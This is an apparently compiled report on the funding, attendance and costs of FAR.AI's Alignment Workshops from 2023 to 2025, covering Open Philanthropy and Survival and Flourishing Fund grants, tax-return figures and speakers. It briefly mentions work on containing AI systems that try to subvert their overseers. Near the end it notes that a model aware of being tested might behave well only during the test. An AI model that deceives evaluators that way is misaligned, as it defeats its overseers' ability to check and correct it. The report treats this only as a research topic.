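# Funding of FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop series, 2023–2025

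## What the Alignment Workshops are and who attends them

The Alignment Workshops are a series of invitation-only meetings on how to make advanced AI systems safe, each lasting one or two days. Researchers from AI companies, universities, governments and nonprofits hear short talks and speak with one another between sessions. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, runs the series, and philanthropic grants help pay for it. Six workshops took place between February 2023 and December 2025. The first has a more complicated history, but FAR.AI hosted the other five.

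AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. In his talk *AGI Safety* at the 2023 New Orleans workshop, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, divided the problem into two parts: getting a system to try to satisfy a person's wishes, and getting it to understand those wishes well enough to succeed.

Gleave also described the four topics the organisers had built the New Orleans programme around, most of which recur at the later workshops. Oversight means telling a system what good behaviour is. Robustness means getting that behaviour reliably, even when someone is trying to trick the system. Interpretability means studying what happens inside a model to see why it fails. Gleave used "governance" to mean technical safety standards and getting developers to follow them.

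FAR.AI was founded in July 2022 and appears as "FAR AI" on older grant pages. By the end of 2023 it had about a dozen staff. Its end-of-year roundup, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), lists three lines of work: research, a coworking space in Berkeley and field-building. The workshops are part of field-building, which means spending to increase the number, skill and coordination of people working on a problem, rather than to fund the research itself. A three-person operations team produced the events, supported the researchers and ran the coworking space.

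The main known funder of these events is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that recommended a grant for the New Orleans workshop, among others. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and grants from before that date carry the old name. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It has helped Good Ventures give more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines and AI safety.

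### How people get in

Anyone can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which covers all of the organisation's events, and FAR.AI chooses whom to invite. Applicants give their position and employer, a link to a Google Scholar profile ("highly preferred") and a few sentences on their research interests. They also say what they hope to get out of the event, whether they already do AI safety research and what most holds them back from doing more. FAR.AI warns applicants not to expect a reply.

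It is hard to judge from outside how selective the workshops are in practice. A fellow in ERA:AI, a Cambridge training programme for people entering AI safety, attended FAR.AI's London workshop in March 2026 and reported in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the fellows who applied, or about four people that the writer knew of. This figure covers only a small group of junior applicants to one workshop held after 2023–2025, and established researchers presumably get invited much more easily. Still, it suggests that FAR.AI turns away many people who want to attend.

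According to the same account, FAR.AI urged attendees to use an app that lists everyone present and lets people book meetings. The writer had three or four scheduled one-to-one conversations a day, in addition to the talks, a discussion group and meals. Under FAR.AI's rules for its next workshop, given in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, all conversation at the venue was off the record by default, though speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record.

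### The six workshops, 2023–2025

Four of the six workshops took place just before NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three big academic conferences in machine learning. This timing is practical because many of the people FAR.AI wants to attend are already travelling to those cities.

| Workshop | Date | Linked conference | Attendance | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | None | 80 | 7 full, 19 lightning |
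| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 | 13 full, 25 lightning |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 | 7 full and a panel, 12 lightning |
| Santa Cruz (Bay Area) | 24–25 October 2024 | None | 160 | 15 full, 16 lightning |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | Over 150 | Over 40 presentations, 20 of them lightning |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | Over 300 | 14 full and several panels, 18 lightning |

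The attendance figures come from the organisers. The talk counts for San Francisco, Santa Cruz and San Diego are tallied from the published programmes. Singapore's total is a looser count than the others because it includes office hours.

Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic organised the San Francisco workshop with colleagues at Cambridge and New York University. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI opened it with remarks on the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas. FAR.AI now lists the meeting as the first of its series. Its page on the event, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, credits researchers from industry labs and universities with organising it and mentions no role for FAR.AI.

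FAR.AI's roundup at the end of that year supports this. It lists two workshops for 2023, with around 150 participants between them. These were New Orleans and the International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of prominent scientists from several countries. New Orleans alone accounts for nearly all of those 150, so the total cannot include San Francisco's 80. But San Francisco and New Orleans clearly belong to the same series. Gleave, speaking in New Orleans, referred to San Francisco as "the last alignment workshop", and FAR.AI's page for the *New Orleans Alignment Workshop* describes that event as the second. FAR.AI most likely took over a series that other people had started, so San Francisco should not count as one of its achievements without further evidence of what it did there.

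*NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024), which FAR.AI published, names FAR.AI as host of the New Orleans workshop and reports 149 participants. (The roundup has "over 140", but it is dated nine days before the workshop began, so Tan's number is the better one.) Gleave thanked Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, as a co-organiser. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, gave the keynote. More than 500 people came to an evening social, a figure separate from the workshop's attendance.

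The Vienna workshop was shorter and smaller. It lasted one day and drew 129 participants, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*. FAR.AI advertised 11 invited speakers, four of whom sat on the opening panel and seven of whom gave talks. About 250 researchers came to an open social afterward, and the next day nearly 100 people attended an "unconference", an informal meeting with 18 more lightning talks and five discussion sessions.

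Three months later in Santa Cruz, FAR.AI returned to a two-day format and held the workshop without a host conference. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) puts attendance at 160. Because there was no conference to get to, the organisers also scheduled evening events, including a fireside chat on what had gone wrong with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the month before.

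FAR.AI's December 2024 newsletter, *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), calls Vienna and the Bay Area "our largest-ever Alignment Workshops yet". The Bay Area workshop had 11 more people than New Orleans, but Vienna had 20 fewer by FAR.AI's own count, and its social was half the size. The claim holds only for the two workshops together, which is a strained reading. The error is small, but the newsletter also asks readers for donations, and the reports on individual events are a safer source for numbers.

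The series then moved to Asia. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 150 researchers at a one-day meeting on the eve of ICLR, where 20 speakers had five minutes each. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 300 attendees at the end of the year, about twice as many as at the largest earlier workshop. The fairest comparison is with New Orleans, since both were two-day meetings in the United States just before NeurIPS, and attendance doubled in the two years between them. Attendance did not rise steadily across the workshops in between.

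Attendance at the five workshops FAR.AI hosted totaled close to 900. The number of different people must be lower, because some attended more than one. Stephen Casper of MIT spoke at all five, and Bengio gave the keynote at three.

FAR.AI also runs many other events that are easy to confuse with the Alignment Workshops. Its list of *Past Events* has a separate category of "specialized workshops", which includes two ControlConf meetings on containing AI systems that try to subvert their overseers, conferences on AI policy in Washington, and a security forum in Paris. The same events budget may well support these too.

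### Who is in the room

FAR.AI describes its attendees by type and does not break them down by employer. In a typical account, Tan lists attendees at the New Orleans workshop from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; academic institutions including UC Berkeley, MIT and the Montreal institute Mila; nonprofits including the Center for AI Safety and the Cooperative AI Foundation; and various government agencies.

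The speakers show more exactly who attends, though they are more senior than the average attendee. The invited speakers at Vienna included Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jan Leike of Anthropic. Six others came from universities or university-affiliated institutes, including Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave one of the lightning talks.

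Small independent groups had more of the main slots at the Santa Cruz workshop. Beth Barnes spoke for METR, which evaluates what AI models can do, and Buck Shlegeris spoke for Redwood Research, which works on how to use AI safely even if it is untrustworthy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described China's safety rules in a policy session that also covered the US, UK and EU.

The San Diego speakers can be counted by affiliation more fully, because FAR.AI printed one beside nearly every name. Of the 14 people who gave full talks, four worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, four were academics, three came from the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, and three came from independent organisations, including FAR.AI. At least 11 of the 18 lightning-talk speakers held university posts, so academics spoke mostly in the short slots. Leading funders of alignment research also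 took part, in a panel on the main stage.

In 2023 FAR.AI said that it aimed its workshops mainly at machine learning researchers, to teach them about AI safety and help them find collaborators. Most of the San Diego speakers already worked on safety or something close to it, as one would expect of speakers, so their backgrounds don't show how many of the other attendees were new to the subject. That number matters a good deal for judging what the money achieved, because introducing newcomers to the field is a different result from helping specialists meet.

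### Programme committees

From Vienna onwards, FAR.AI has named a programme committee for most of its workshops. It thanks the members without describing their duties, but they presumably choose topics and speakers, as such committees normally do at academic conferences.

The *Vienna Alignment Workshop* page lists five committee members: Phuong of Google DeepMind; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK institute; Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin; and Gleave. According to the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* page, the Santa Cruz committee kept Trager and Gleave and added Dawn Song of UC Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, and Anca Dragan, who directed safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while holding a post at UC Berkeley.

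The mix gives each of the main groups of attendees some say over the agenda, and it presumably helps with recruiting speakers. It also lets the companies building the most advanced systems help plan a meeting about the risks of those systems. Their employees are a minority of the organizers, with one of five at Vienna, one at Santa Cruz (Dragan, who works in both industry and academia), and two at San Diego. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* page lists those two as Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse, who divides his time between Anthropic and the University of Toronto.

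Committee members often speak at the workshops. Phuong gave a talk at Vienna, and Trager sat on a panel that Gleave moderated. Dragan opened the Santa Cruz meeting, where Song and Gleave also spoke, and everyone on the committee except Grosse was on the programme at San Diego. Overlap between the organisers, speakers and audience is not improper in a field this small, but praise for the workshops from any of them is best read with that in mind.

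FAR.AI has continued the series in 2026. More than 200 people attended the London workshop on 2–3 March (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026), and nearly 200 attended the Seoul workshop, held alongside ICML, on 6 July (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

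## Which grants paid for the workshops

Open Philanthropy has published only one grant for a specific Alignment Workshop, $166,500 for the New Orleans meeting in December 2023. FAR.AI presumably paid for the later workshops out of larger grants that also cover other work. It has not published how it divided those grants, so outsiders can only examine what each one allowed FAR.AI to spend money on.

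The relevant grants fall into three classes. A named grant's published purpose is a particular workshop, so all of it counts as workshop money. A programme grant pays for a group of activities that includes the workshops, so an unknown part of it counts. General support can go to anything FAR.AI does, including research salaries and rent, and may not have paid for any workshops.

These are the Open Philanthropy grants that could have paid for workshops between 2023 and 2025:

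| Award date | Amount | Period | Stated purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $625,000 | Not stated | General support | General support |
| Mid-2023 | $460,000 | Not stated | General support | General support |
| After August 2023 | $166,500 | One event | Two-day workshop before NeurIPS 2023 | Named |
| April 2024 | $1,800,000 | Two years | FAR.Futures: events, outreach and other programmes | Programme |
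| April 2024 | $2,160,000 | Three years | General support | General support |
| April 2025 | $6,650,000 (reported) | Two years | AI field-building | Programme |

The two programme grants total $8.45 million, about 50 times the named grant. Any estimate of Open Philanthropy's workshop spending therefore depends mostly on how much of the programme money one assigns to the workshops.

### New Orleans

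Good Ventures lists the New Orleans grant in almost the same words as Open Philanthropy. Both websites are describing the same grant, so anyone adding up FAR.AI's income from the two would count it twice.

Neither listing gives the workshop's budget, and FAR.AI probably raised more than $166,500 for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs rounds in which evaluators recommend grants, mostly of money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $187,500 for a "Gleave Alignment Summit" among the results for the second half of 2023. Tallinn gave this money through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time, and $134,500 of it was a first instalment.

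The entry lists the receiving charity and the purpose as "TBD", so the link to New Orleans is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Lightspeed labelled many of its grants with the applicant's surname, and Adam Gleave was then organising the New Orleans workshop. The application deadline in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* was five months before the event. The main alternative is FAR.AI's other large meeting that year, the International Dialogue on AI Safety, but "alignment summit" describes it less well.

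If the inference is right, the New Orleans workshop had at least $354,000 in dedicated funding, and Open Philanthropy provided slightly less than half. The workshop would have had a second backer, making it harder to credit the whole event to Open Philanthropy's grant.

### The FAR.Futures grants

In 2024 Open Philanthropy began funding FAR.AI's events as a programme. Its *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) records a grant of $1.8 million over two years for FAR.Futures, the name for FAR.AI's events, outreach and other field-building work. The grant almost certainly covers the Alignment Workshops, which are FAR.AI's main event series, though its description doesn't mention them. The Vienna workshop took place three months after the award and the Santa Cruz workshop six months after.

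FAR.Futures also covers FAR.AI's other events, so even a well-documented programme grant says little about any one workshop.

Websites that compile grant data report a much larger successor, a grant of $6.65 million over two years, awarded in April 2025. One of them, Longterm Wiki, rounds the amount to $6.7 million and lists the grant as "AI Field Building (2025)". No page from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures has been found that confirms the amount or the purpose. The main reason to think the grant continues the funding of FAR.Futures is that its title matches that of the 2024 grant.

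On these figures, annual funding rose from $900,000 under the first grant to about $3.3 million under the second. The second grant came halfway through the first grant's two years. If both ran in full, FAR.Futures had about $4.2 million from Open Philanthropy for the year from April 2025.

The workshops did not grow nearly that much. FAR.AI held two in 2024 and two in 2025, although the San Diego workshop was much larger than the others. Much of the increase probably went to other activities or to events after 2025. Assigning the whole $6.65 million to the Alignment Workshops, or to the period up to San Diego, would be a serious mistake.

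### General support, including Jaan Tallinn's

General support matters most for the New Orleans workshop, which took place before the first FAR.Futures grant. General support is also the most likely source of at least part of the salaries of FAR.AI's small operations team, which did much more than run events.

Open Philanthropy made three such grants. The first, listed in its *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* (2022), was $625,000, awarded five months after FAR.AI's founding. The second was $460,000 in 2023. The third, listed in Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024), was $2.16 million over three years. Good Ventures notes that this amount "was updated in July 2025" but does not give the previous amount.

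The date of the $460,000 grant is slightly uncertain. Longterm Wiki puts it in July 2023, and the 2024 general support grant also refers to support in July 2023, but the New Orleans grant refers to support in August 2023. These could be two dates for the same grant, or there could have been another grant that summer.

Tallinn gave FAR.AI more general support than Open Philanthropy did in the year of the New Orleans workshop. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) recommends $2,028,000. The second-half round adds $404,000, plus $472,577 through Lightspeed. The total for 2023 is about $2.9 million, compared with $1,085,000 from Open Philanthropy's December 2022 and mid-2023 grants combined. The fund warns that some recommendations may not become grants, so the amount paid could be lower. If general support helped pay for the New Orleans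 workshop, a good part of that money was probably Tallinn's.

His support continued on a smaller scale. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $383,000. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $919,000, of which $200,000 was unconditional and $719,000 was a matching pledge. Tallinn would add 25 cents for each dollar FAR.AI raised elsewhere by 30 September 2026, so FAR.AI needed almost $2.9 million in outside donations to collect the full pledge.

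### Large grants that paid for other things

Several of FAR.AI's largest grants have nothing to do with workshops, and including them would inflate the cost of the series several times over.

Two of the grants pay for alignment research projects mentored by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. The first was $645,750 in January 2024. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* (2024) lists the second at $2.4 million, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)* lists it at $680,000 and notes that the amount changed in September 2025. The descriptions are otherwise nearly identical, so this is almost certainly one grant that Open Philanthropy later cut by more than two-thirds. The reason is not public. A total based on the older figure would be $1.7 million too high.

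Other grants pay for FAR.Labs, the coworking space in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave it $280,000 in 2023 and, in 2024, another $1.7 million over three years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $1,063,000 in the first half of 2023. The office may help the same community that the workshops serve, but an evaluation of the workshops should not include the office's costs.

The largest exclusion is $12 million for regranting, which FAR.AI passes on to other researchers and so cannot spend on workshops. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page credits the whole sum to Open Philanthropy. The projects it lists include work by Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich on how superhuman systems fail and by Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara on automated testing of language models. FAR.AI chooses the recipients from researchers nominated by experts.

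The communications grant is harder to classify. Good Ventures lists $2,420,253 over two years for expanding FAR.AI's "communications and outreach efforts". FAR.AI publishes recordings of its workshop talks, and some of this money could have paid for editing or promoting them. Outreach is also part of FAR.Futures, so the stated purposes of the two grants overlap. But the communications grant's stated purpose is communications rather than events, and the workshops would take place without it.

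These Open Philanthropy grants for research projects, FAR.Labs, regranting and communications total about $17.7 million, using the lower figure for the research grant. That is about twice the two programme grants combined.

### The September 2025 grant and FAR.AI's announcement

In September 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded a grant reported at $28.675 million, which Longterm Wiki rounds to $29 million and lists as "AI Safety Research and Field-building". Its reported purposes are chiefly research and governance staff, although the title suggests a programme grant that includes events. It also came after five of the six workshops. At most a small part could have gone to the sixth, in San Diego, so the grant does not belong in a total of workshop funding for 2023–2025.

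FAR.AI's account of its plans supports this reading. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (January 2026) describes four areas of growth. FAR.AI planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance division and support at least 20 fellows a year. The last area listed is field-building, where it planned to hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two and add technical workshops, hackathons and "consensus-building forums".

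London and Seoul were the first two workshops of 2026. FAR.AI's newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* also advertised a Bay Area event, which would be the third of the three if it belonged to the series. The series page, *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, listed London and Seoul but no Bay Area workshop.

The announcement names five principal supporters for 2025:

- Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called
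- Schmidt Sciences, the science philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University
- the AI Safety Fund, supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded

FAR.AI does not say how much each funder gave or link any of them to the workshops. It has several funders but depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, even though it says its "diversified funding" makes it more resilient. Open Philanthropy's April and September awards total about $35.3 million, more than the $30 million headline figure. Even if FAR.AI left the April award out of its total, the September award would account for nearly all of the $30 million.

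### San Francisco and the 2025 workshops

It is not publicly known who paid for the San Francisco workshop of February 2023. Neither the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* page nor *alignment workshop talks*, the post that released the recordings, names a funder. The AI companies whose researchers helped organise the meeting may have covered some of the cost, but nothing published confirms that. FAR.AI had Open Philanthropy's first general support grant by then, but without evidence that FAR.AI helped run the meeting, there is no good reason to count any of that grant as funding for it.

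No sponsor is publicly known for either 2025 workshop. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* page and *Singapore Alignment Workshop* (2025) both credit a programme committee but no funder.

The FAR.Futures grants are the obvious candidates for funding both the Singapore and San Diego workshops. The Singapore workshop took place in the same month as the second award, so the first grant, made a year earlier, is the more likely source. Both grants had been awarded by the time of the San Diego workshop, so FAR.AI could have used either. A company or university might also have lent a venue or paid for a dinner without appearing in any grants database, so the known grants may understate the support the workshops received.

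### Money that passes through other charities

Tax records are an imperfect check on these grants because the charity that pays a grant is not always the organisation that recommended it. Some donors give through an intermediary, which holds their money and makes grants on their advice. The intermediary's tax return lists the charities it paid but usually not the donor or adviser behind each payment.

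FAR.AI reportedly received $14,420,253 from one such intermediary, National Philanthropic Trust. The payment is probably two Open Philanthropy grants under another name, $12 million for regranting and $2,420,253 for communications. Together they equal the payment exactly, and two unrelated amounts would be very unlikely to match to the dollar. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as neither grant's published description mentions the trust. If this is right, none of the payment was for workshops, and adding it to Open Philanthropy's grants would count $14.4 million twice.

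FAR.AI has also been an intermediary. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, with FAR.AI as the receiving charity. That money could appear as income on FAR.AI's tax return even though it was meant for another group. It was larger than the $383,000 the fund recommended for FAR.AI itself in the same round.

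### What the funders have said about their reasons

Open Philanthropy has published almost nothing about why it made these grants. Its only public explanation of the New Orleans grant is two sentences long. They give the amount, recipient and event, and describe the grant as following earlier support and as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". They don't include a budget, an attendance target or an account of what the workshop was supposed to change.

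The FAR.Futures grant was more than ten times as large, but its description isn't any longer. The closest thing to a reason in it is the programme's aim of "helping to build and coordinate the fields of AI safety research and governance". Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many events it expected or how it would know whether the fields had become better coordinated. It presumably had a budget and a fuller internal case before committing $1.8 million, but outsiders can't check whether the workshops met the funder's goals because those goals are private.

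The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains its method in more detail. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do for each applicant, and software turns those estimates into recommended grants. The fund does not publish the reasons behind individual estimates, but its 2025 results attribute $676,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000 to a simulated evaluator that averages the views of all the real ones. This suggests that FAR.AI had fairly broad support among the evaluators. They were judging FAR.AI as a whole, however, so the results do not show what they thought of the workshops.

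Open Philanthropy also changed which of its programmes funded this work. The general support grants of 2022 and 2023, the first FAR.Labs grant and the New Orleans grant came under its AI risk programme. In 2024 the FAR.Futures grant, the new general support grant and the second FAR.Labs grant came under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which funds efforts to bring people into work on such risks and help them do it well. The research grants and the communications grant stayed with the AI risk programme, so outreach funding was still split between the two.

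Open Philanthropy has not explained the move. It may have been mostly administrative, but it is consistent with the funder first seeing the workshops as a contribution to AI safety research and later as a way to build the field. If the purpose is to build the field, it makes sense to judge the workshops by whether they brought capable people into AI safety or made those already there more effective.

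## What a workshop costs

No budget for any single Alignment Workshop is public. In its 2025 job advertisement *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, FAR.AI mentions "a large and growing budget dedicated to convening the field" but gives no figure. It used the same phrase in a 2026 advertisement, reposted by Remotive as *Senior Programs & Strategy Manager @FAR.AI*, for a job covering at least 12 events a year.

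Outsiders can still estimate the cost per participant in two ways. Dividing the grants for New Orleans by the number of participants probably gives too low a figure. Dividing FAR.AI's total events spending for 2024 by attendance at that year's two workshops gives too high a figure.

| Basis | Money | Participants | Per participant | Per participant per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, Open Philanthropy grant only | $166,500 | 149 | $1,117 | $559 |
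| New Orleans, adding Jaan Tallinn's probable grant | $354,000 | 149 | $2,376 | $1,188 |
| Vienna and Santa Cruz, all 2024 events spending | $1,957,949 | 289 | $6,775 | $4,361 |
| Vienna and Santa Cruz, less $580,000 assumed for the Safe AI Forum | $1,377,949 | 289 | $4,768 | $3,069 |

FAR.AI probably spent between $2,400 and $4,800 per participant, excluding general overhead such as accounting and insurance. The evidence doesn't support a narrower range.

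### New Orleans

The $1,117 figure is one funder's contribution per participant. It leaves out other grants, any staff time FAR.AI paid for from general support, and the fares and hotel bills that employers covered. Many participants were going to NeurIPS anyway, so much of their travel would have cost the same without the workshop.

Staff time alone could change the figure a lot. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Project Manager (Events)*, FAR.AI offered $115,000 to $150,000 a year for one person to lead events. A year of that salary would use up most of the New Orleans grant.

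Adding the $187,500 that Tallinn probably gave for the same event more than doubles the cost per participant, to $2,376. If he paid only the first instalment, the cost is about $2,020. Some of the money may also have gone to the evening social, which had more than three times as many guests as the workshop.

### The 2024 tax return

Actual spending is available for 2024. FAR.AI's Form 990, the public return that US nonprofits file each year, lists $1,957,949 for its events and workshops programme, about 23% of its total spending of $8,602,996. These figures come from Siviq, a website that republishes Form 990 data. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, a saved copy of the news organisation ProPublica's page on the charity, gives the same figure for total spending.

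FAR.AI did not spend its whole events line on the Vienna and Santa Cruz workshops, so dividing the line by their attendance, which gives $6,775 per participant, does not give an accurate cost. FAR.AI says the line also covers smaller specialised sessions with researchers, companies and policymakers. *Past Events* lists one such workshop, held in Berkeley in April 2024, on designing AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, as well as a weekly seminar.

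The largest other item is probably the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In 2024 the forum was a "fiscally sponsored" project, operating under the legal and financial umbrella of FAR.AI, which employed its staff. According to *Head of Events (Safe AI Forum)* (2024), the forum expected to hold two dialogues a year and planned to add smaller workshops. International travel and security presumably make the dialogues expensive per attendee.

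In its return, FAR.AI reported spending on four programmes: research, the coworking space, events and grantmaking. These add up exactly to its total programme spending, so the forum's programme costs must be in one of them, probably events.

The forum's actual cost is not public. The $580,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for it in 2024 is a reasonable estimate, though the cost could have been higher or lower. Subtracting that amount leaves $4,768 per participant. This figure is more likely too high than too low, because it still includes the specialised workshops, probably the seminar, and perhaps staff time spent preparing for two events in early 2025.

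Including general overhead would raise the estimate. FAR.AI reported $1,085,613 in management costs, separate from its programme spending. Events made up 26% of programme spending, and the same share of management costs would add about $283,000, or nearly $1,000 per participant.

The average also obscures that Santa Cruz probably cost a good deal more per person than Vienna. The Santa Cruz workshop lasted twice as long and had no conference to bring people there, so somebody had to pay for travel and lodging just for the workshop.

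### Travel and catering

The return also breaks down spending by type, but only for FAR.AI as a whole. In 2024, FAR.AI spent $576,049 on travel and $433,422 on meals and catering. Neither amount can be attributed to the workshops alone. FAR.AI's researchers travel to conferences, and the travel total presumably includes the Safe AI Forum's travel. Much of the catering may have been for the Berkeley office, where FAR.AI offers its staff lunch and dinner and 40 to 50 people use the coworking space.

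If FAR.AI had spent all of its programme travel and catering money on the Vienna and Santa Cruz workshops, it would have spent about $3,300 per participant. The real amount under those two headings was lower. Form 990 also has a line for conferences and meetings, but FAR.AI reported nothing there, so it must have put venue hire under other headings.

### 2023 and 2025

Siviq lists FAR.AI's total 2023 spending as $2,800,898 but does not list its spending on events. The two grants that were probably for the New Orleans workshop equal about 13% of that total, so a single workshop was a large project for FAR.AI at the time. The programme section of FAR.AI's full 2023 return, posted on its page *We are committed to transparency*, may list the events figure.

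As of August 2026, the same page had no return for 2025. This is the more serious gap, because the largest workshop and the reported $6.65 million grant both came that year. Even with the return, the cost of the 2025 workshops would be hard to isolate, because *Past Events* lists four specialised events that year besides Singapore and San Diego. Dividing the events line by attendance at the two Alignment Workshops could overstate their cost per attendee by even more than it does for 2024.

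### How the grants compare with the spending

The first FAR.Futures grant was $1.8 million over two years. An even split gives $900,000 a year, or 46% of FAR.AI's 2024 events spending. The award came in April 2024, so counting only nine months of that year gives $675,000, or 34%. But FAR.AI may not have spent the money evenly, and the whole grant would have covered 92% of that year's events spending. These percentages assume that FAR.AI used the grant only for events, although Open Philanthropy also meant it for outreach and other programmes.

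On an even spread, FAR.AI needed about $1.06 million from elsewhere. It had plenty of possible sources:

- The $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum would fill more than half of the gap, if the forum's costs are in the events line.
- Open Philanthropy's 2024 general support grant averages $720,000 a year, and FAR.AI could spend it on anything.
- Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of grants from tax returns, lists $300,000 from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and $367,304 from Founders Pledge in 2024. The stated purposes, "special initiatives" and "fund charitable activities", are vague enough to include events.
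- FAR.AI began 2024 with $5.3 million that donors had not restricted to particular uses. It ended the year with $7.7 million, so it did not have to run down its savings to pay for events.

The largest 2024 entry on Grantable's list is $6,015,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which is another intermediary. The foundation's 2022 grant to FAR.AI was $625,000, exactly the amount of Open Philanthropy's first general support grant. Some of the $6,015,000 is probably Open Philanthropy money, possibly including the FAR.Futures grant, so it should not be counted as coming from a separate funder.

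Open Philanthropy may therefore have funded anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the 2024 events spending, or less than a third if much of the FAR.Futures grant went to outreach. If both FAR.Futures grants ran as reported, they provided about $4.2 million for the year from April 2025, more than twice what FAR.AI spent on events in 2024. Open Philanthropy's money alone could then have paid for the whole events programme, unless FAR.AI's costs rose very quickly.

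### Whether attendees pay

Attendance is probably free. The *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* does not mention a fee, and *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a fellow's account of the 2026 London workshop, mentions meals but no charge. This is weak evidence, since neither source is about costs.

FAR.AI's tax return lists $429,091 in earned revenue for 2024 without breaking it down. Even if all of it had come from attendees' fees, it would have covered only 22% of event expenses. Most of it probably came from the coworking space and from paid consulting for AI companies.

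It is less clear who pays for travel. FAR.AI doesn't ask on the form whether applicants need financial help, but its job advertisement, *Senior Project Manager (Events)*, includes "travel and accommodations" among the duties. FAR.AI probably pays for at least some people, most likely speakers and others without an employer to cover the trip. The advertisement also mentions dealing with sponsors, who may pay for things that don't appear in FAR.AI's accounts.

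The accounts also leave out the cost of participants' time. The Vienna and Santa Cruz workshops took up 449 working days, counting one day for each person at Vienna and two at Santa Cruz. FAR.AI paid one of its own research scientists $144,055 in 2024, including benefits, or about $554 per working day. At that rate, the participants' time was worth roughly $250,000. The real figure is probably higher, since researchers at the big AI companies earn far more. Not all of this is a loss, because people can do useful work at a workshop.

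### What else the money buys

Organisers of similar invitation-only meetings rarely publish detailed accounts, so the most practical comparison is with FAR.AI's other programmes. In 2024 FAR.AI spent $1,142,509 on its coworking space, or roughly $23,000 to $29,000 per member. On the estimates above, one workshop place costs about as much as one to two and a half months of a coworking membership.

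FAR.AI's research programme cost $2,956,925 and produced 12 papers, or about $246,000 per paper. At that price, the 2024 events budget would have paid for about eight more papers. The actual cost per paper was lower because the research budget also covered testing AI companies' models for weaknesses and supporting outside researchers.

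## What the workshops produced and whether they built the field

The most visible product of the workshops is their recorded talks. The programmes for the six events list about 175 of them, excluding panels and office hours. The San Francisco organisers released recordings and transcripts, including audience questions and interruptions. FAR.AI has put recordings from the later workshops on its website and YouTube channel.

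The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* page lists 32 recorded sessions, the same as the number of full and lightning talks. It does not list the fireside chat with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, the panel of leading alignment funders, or the closing session, in which staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spoke about safety at their companies. Speakers may have preferred to keep these discussions off the record, but they are the ones an outsider judging the field would most want to hear.

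FAR.AI's reports on the workshops give no viewing figures. Anyone could add up the view counts on YouTube, but the total would not show how many viewers were researchers who might change their work.

### What the speakers said

Ilya Sutskever opened the February 2023 workshop in San Francisco with remarks on artificial general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy later spoke about how "situational awareness" makes safety hard to measure. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during the test.

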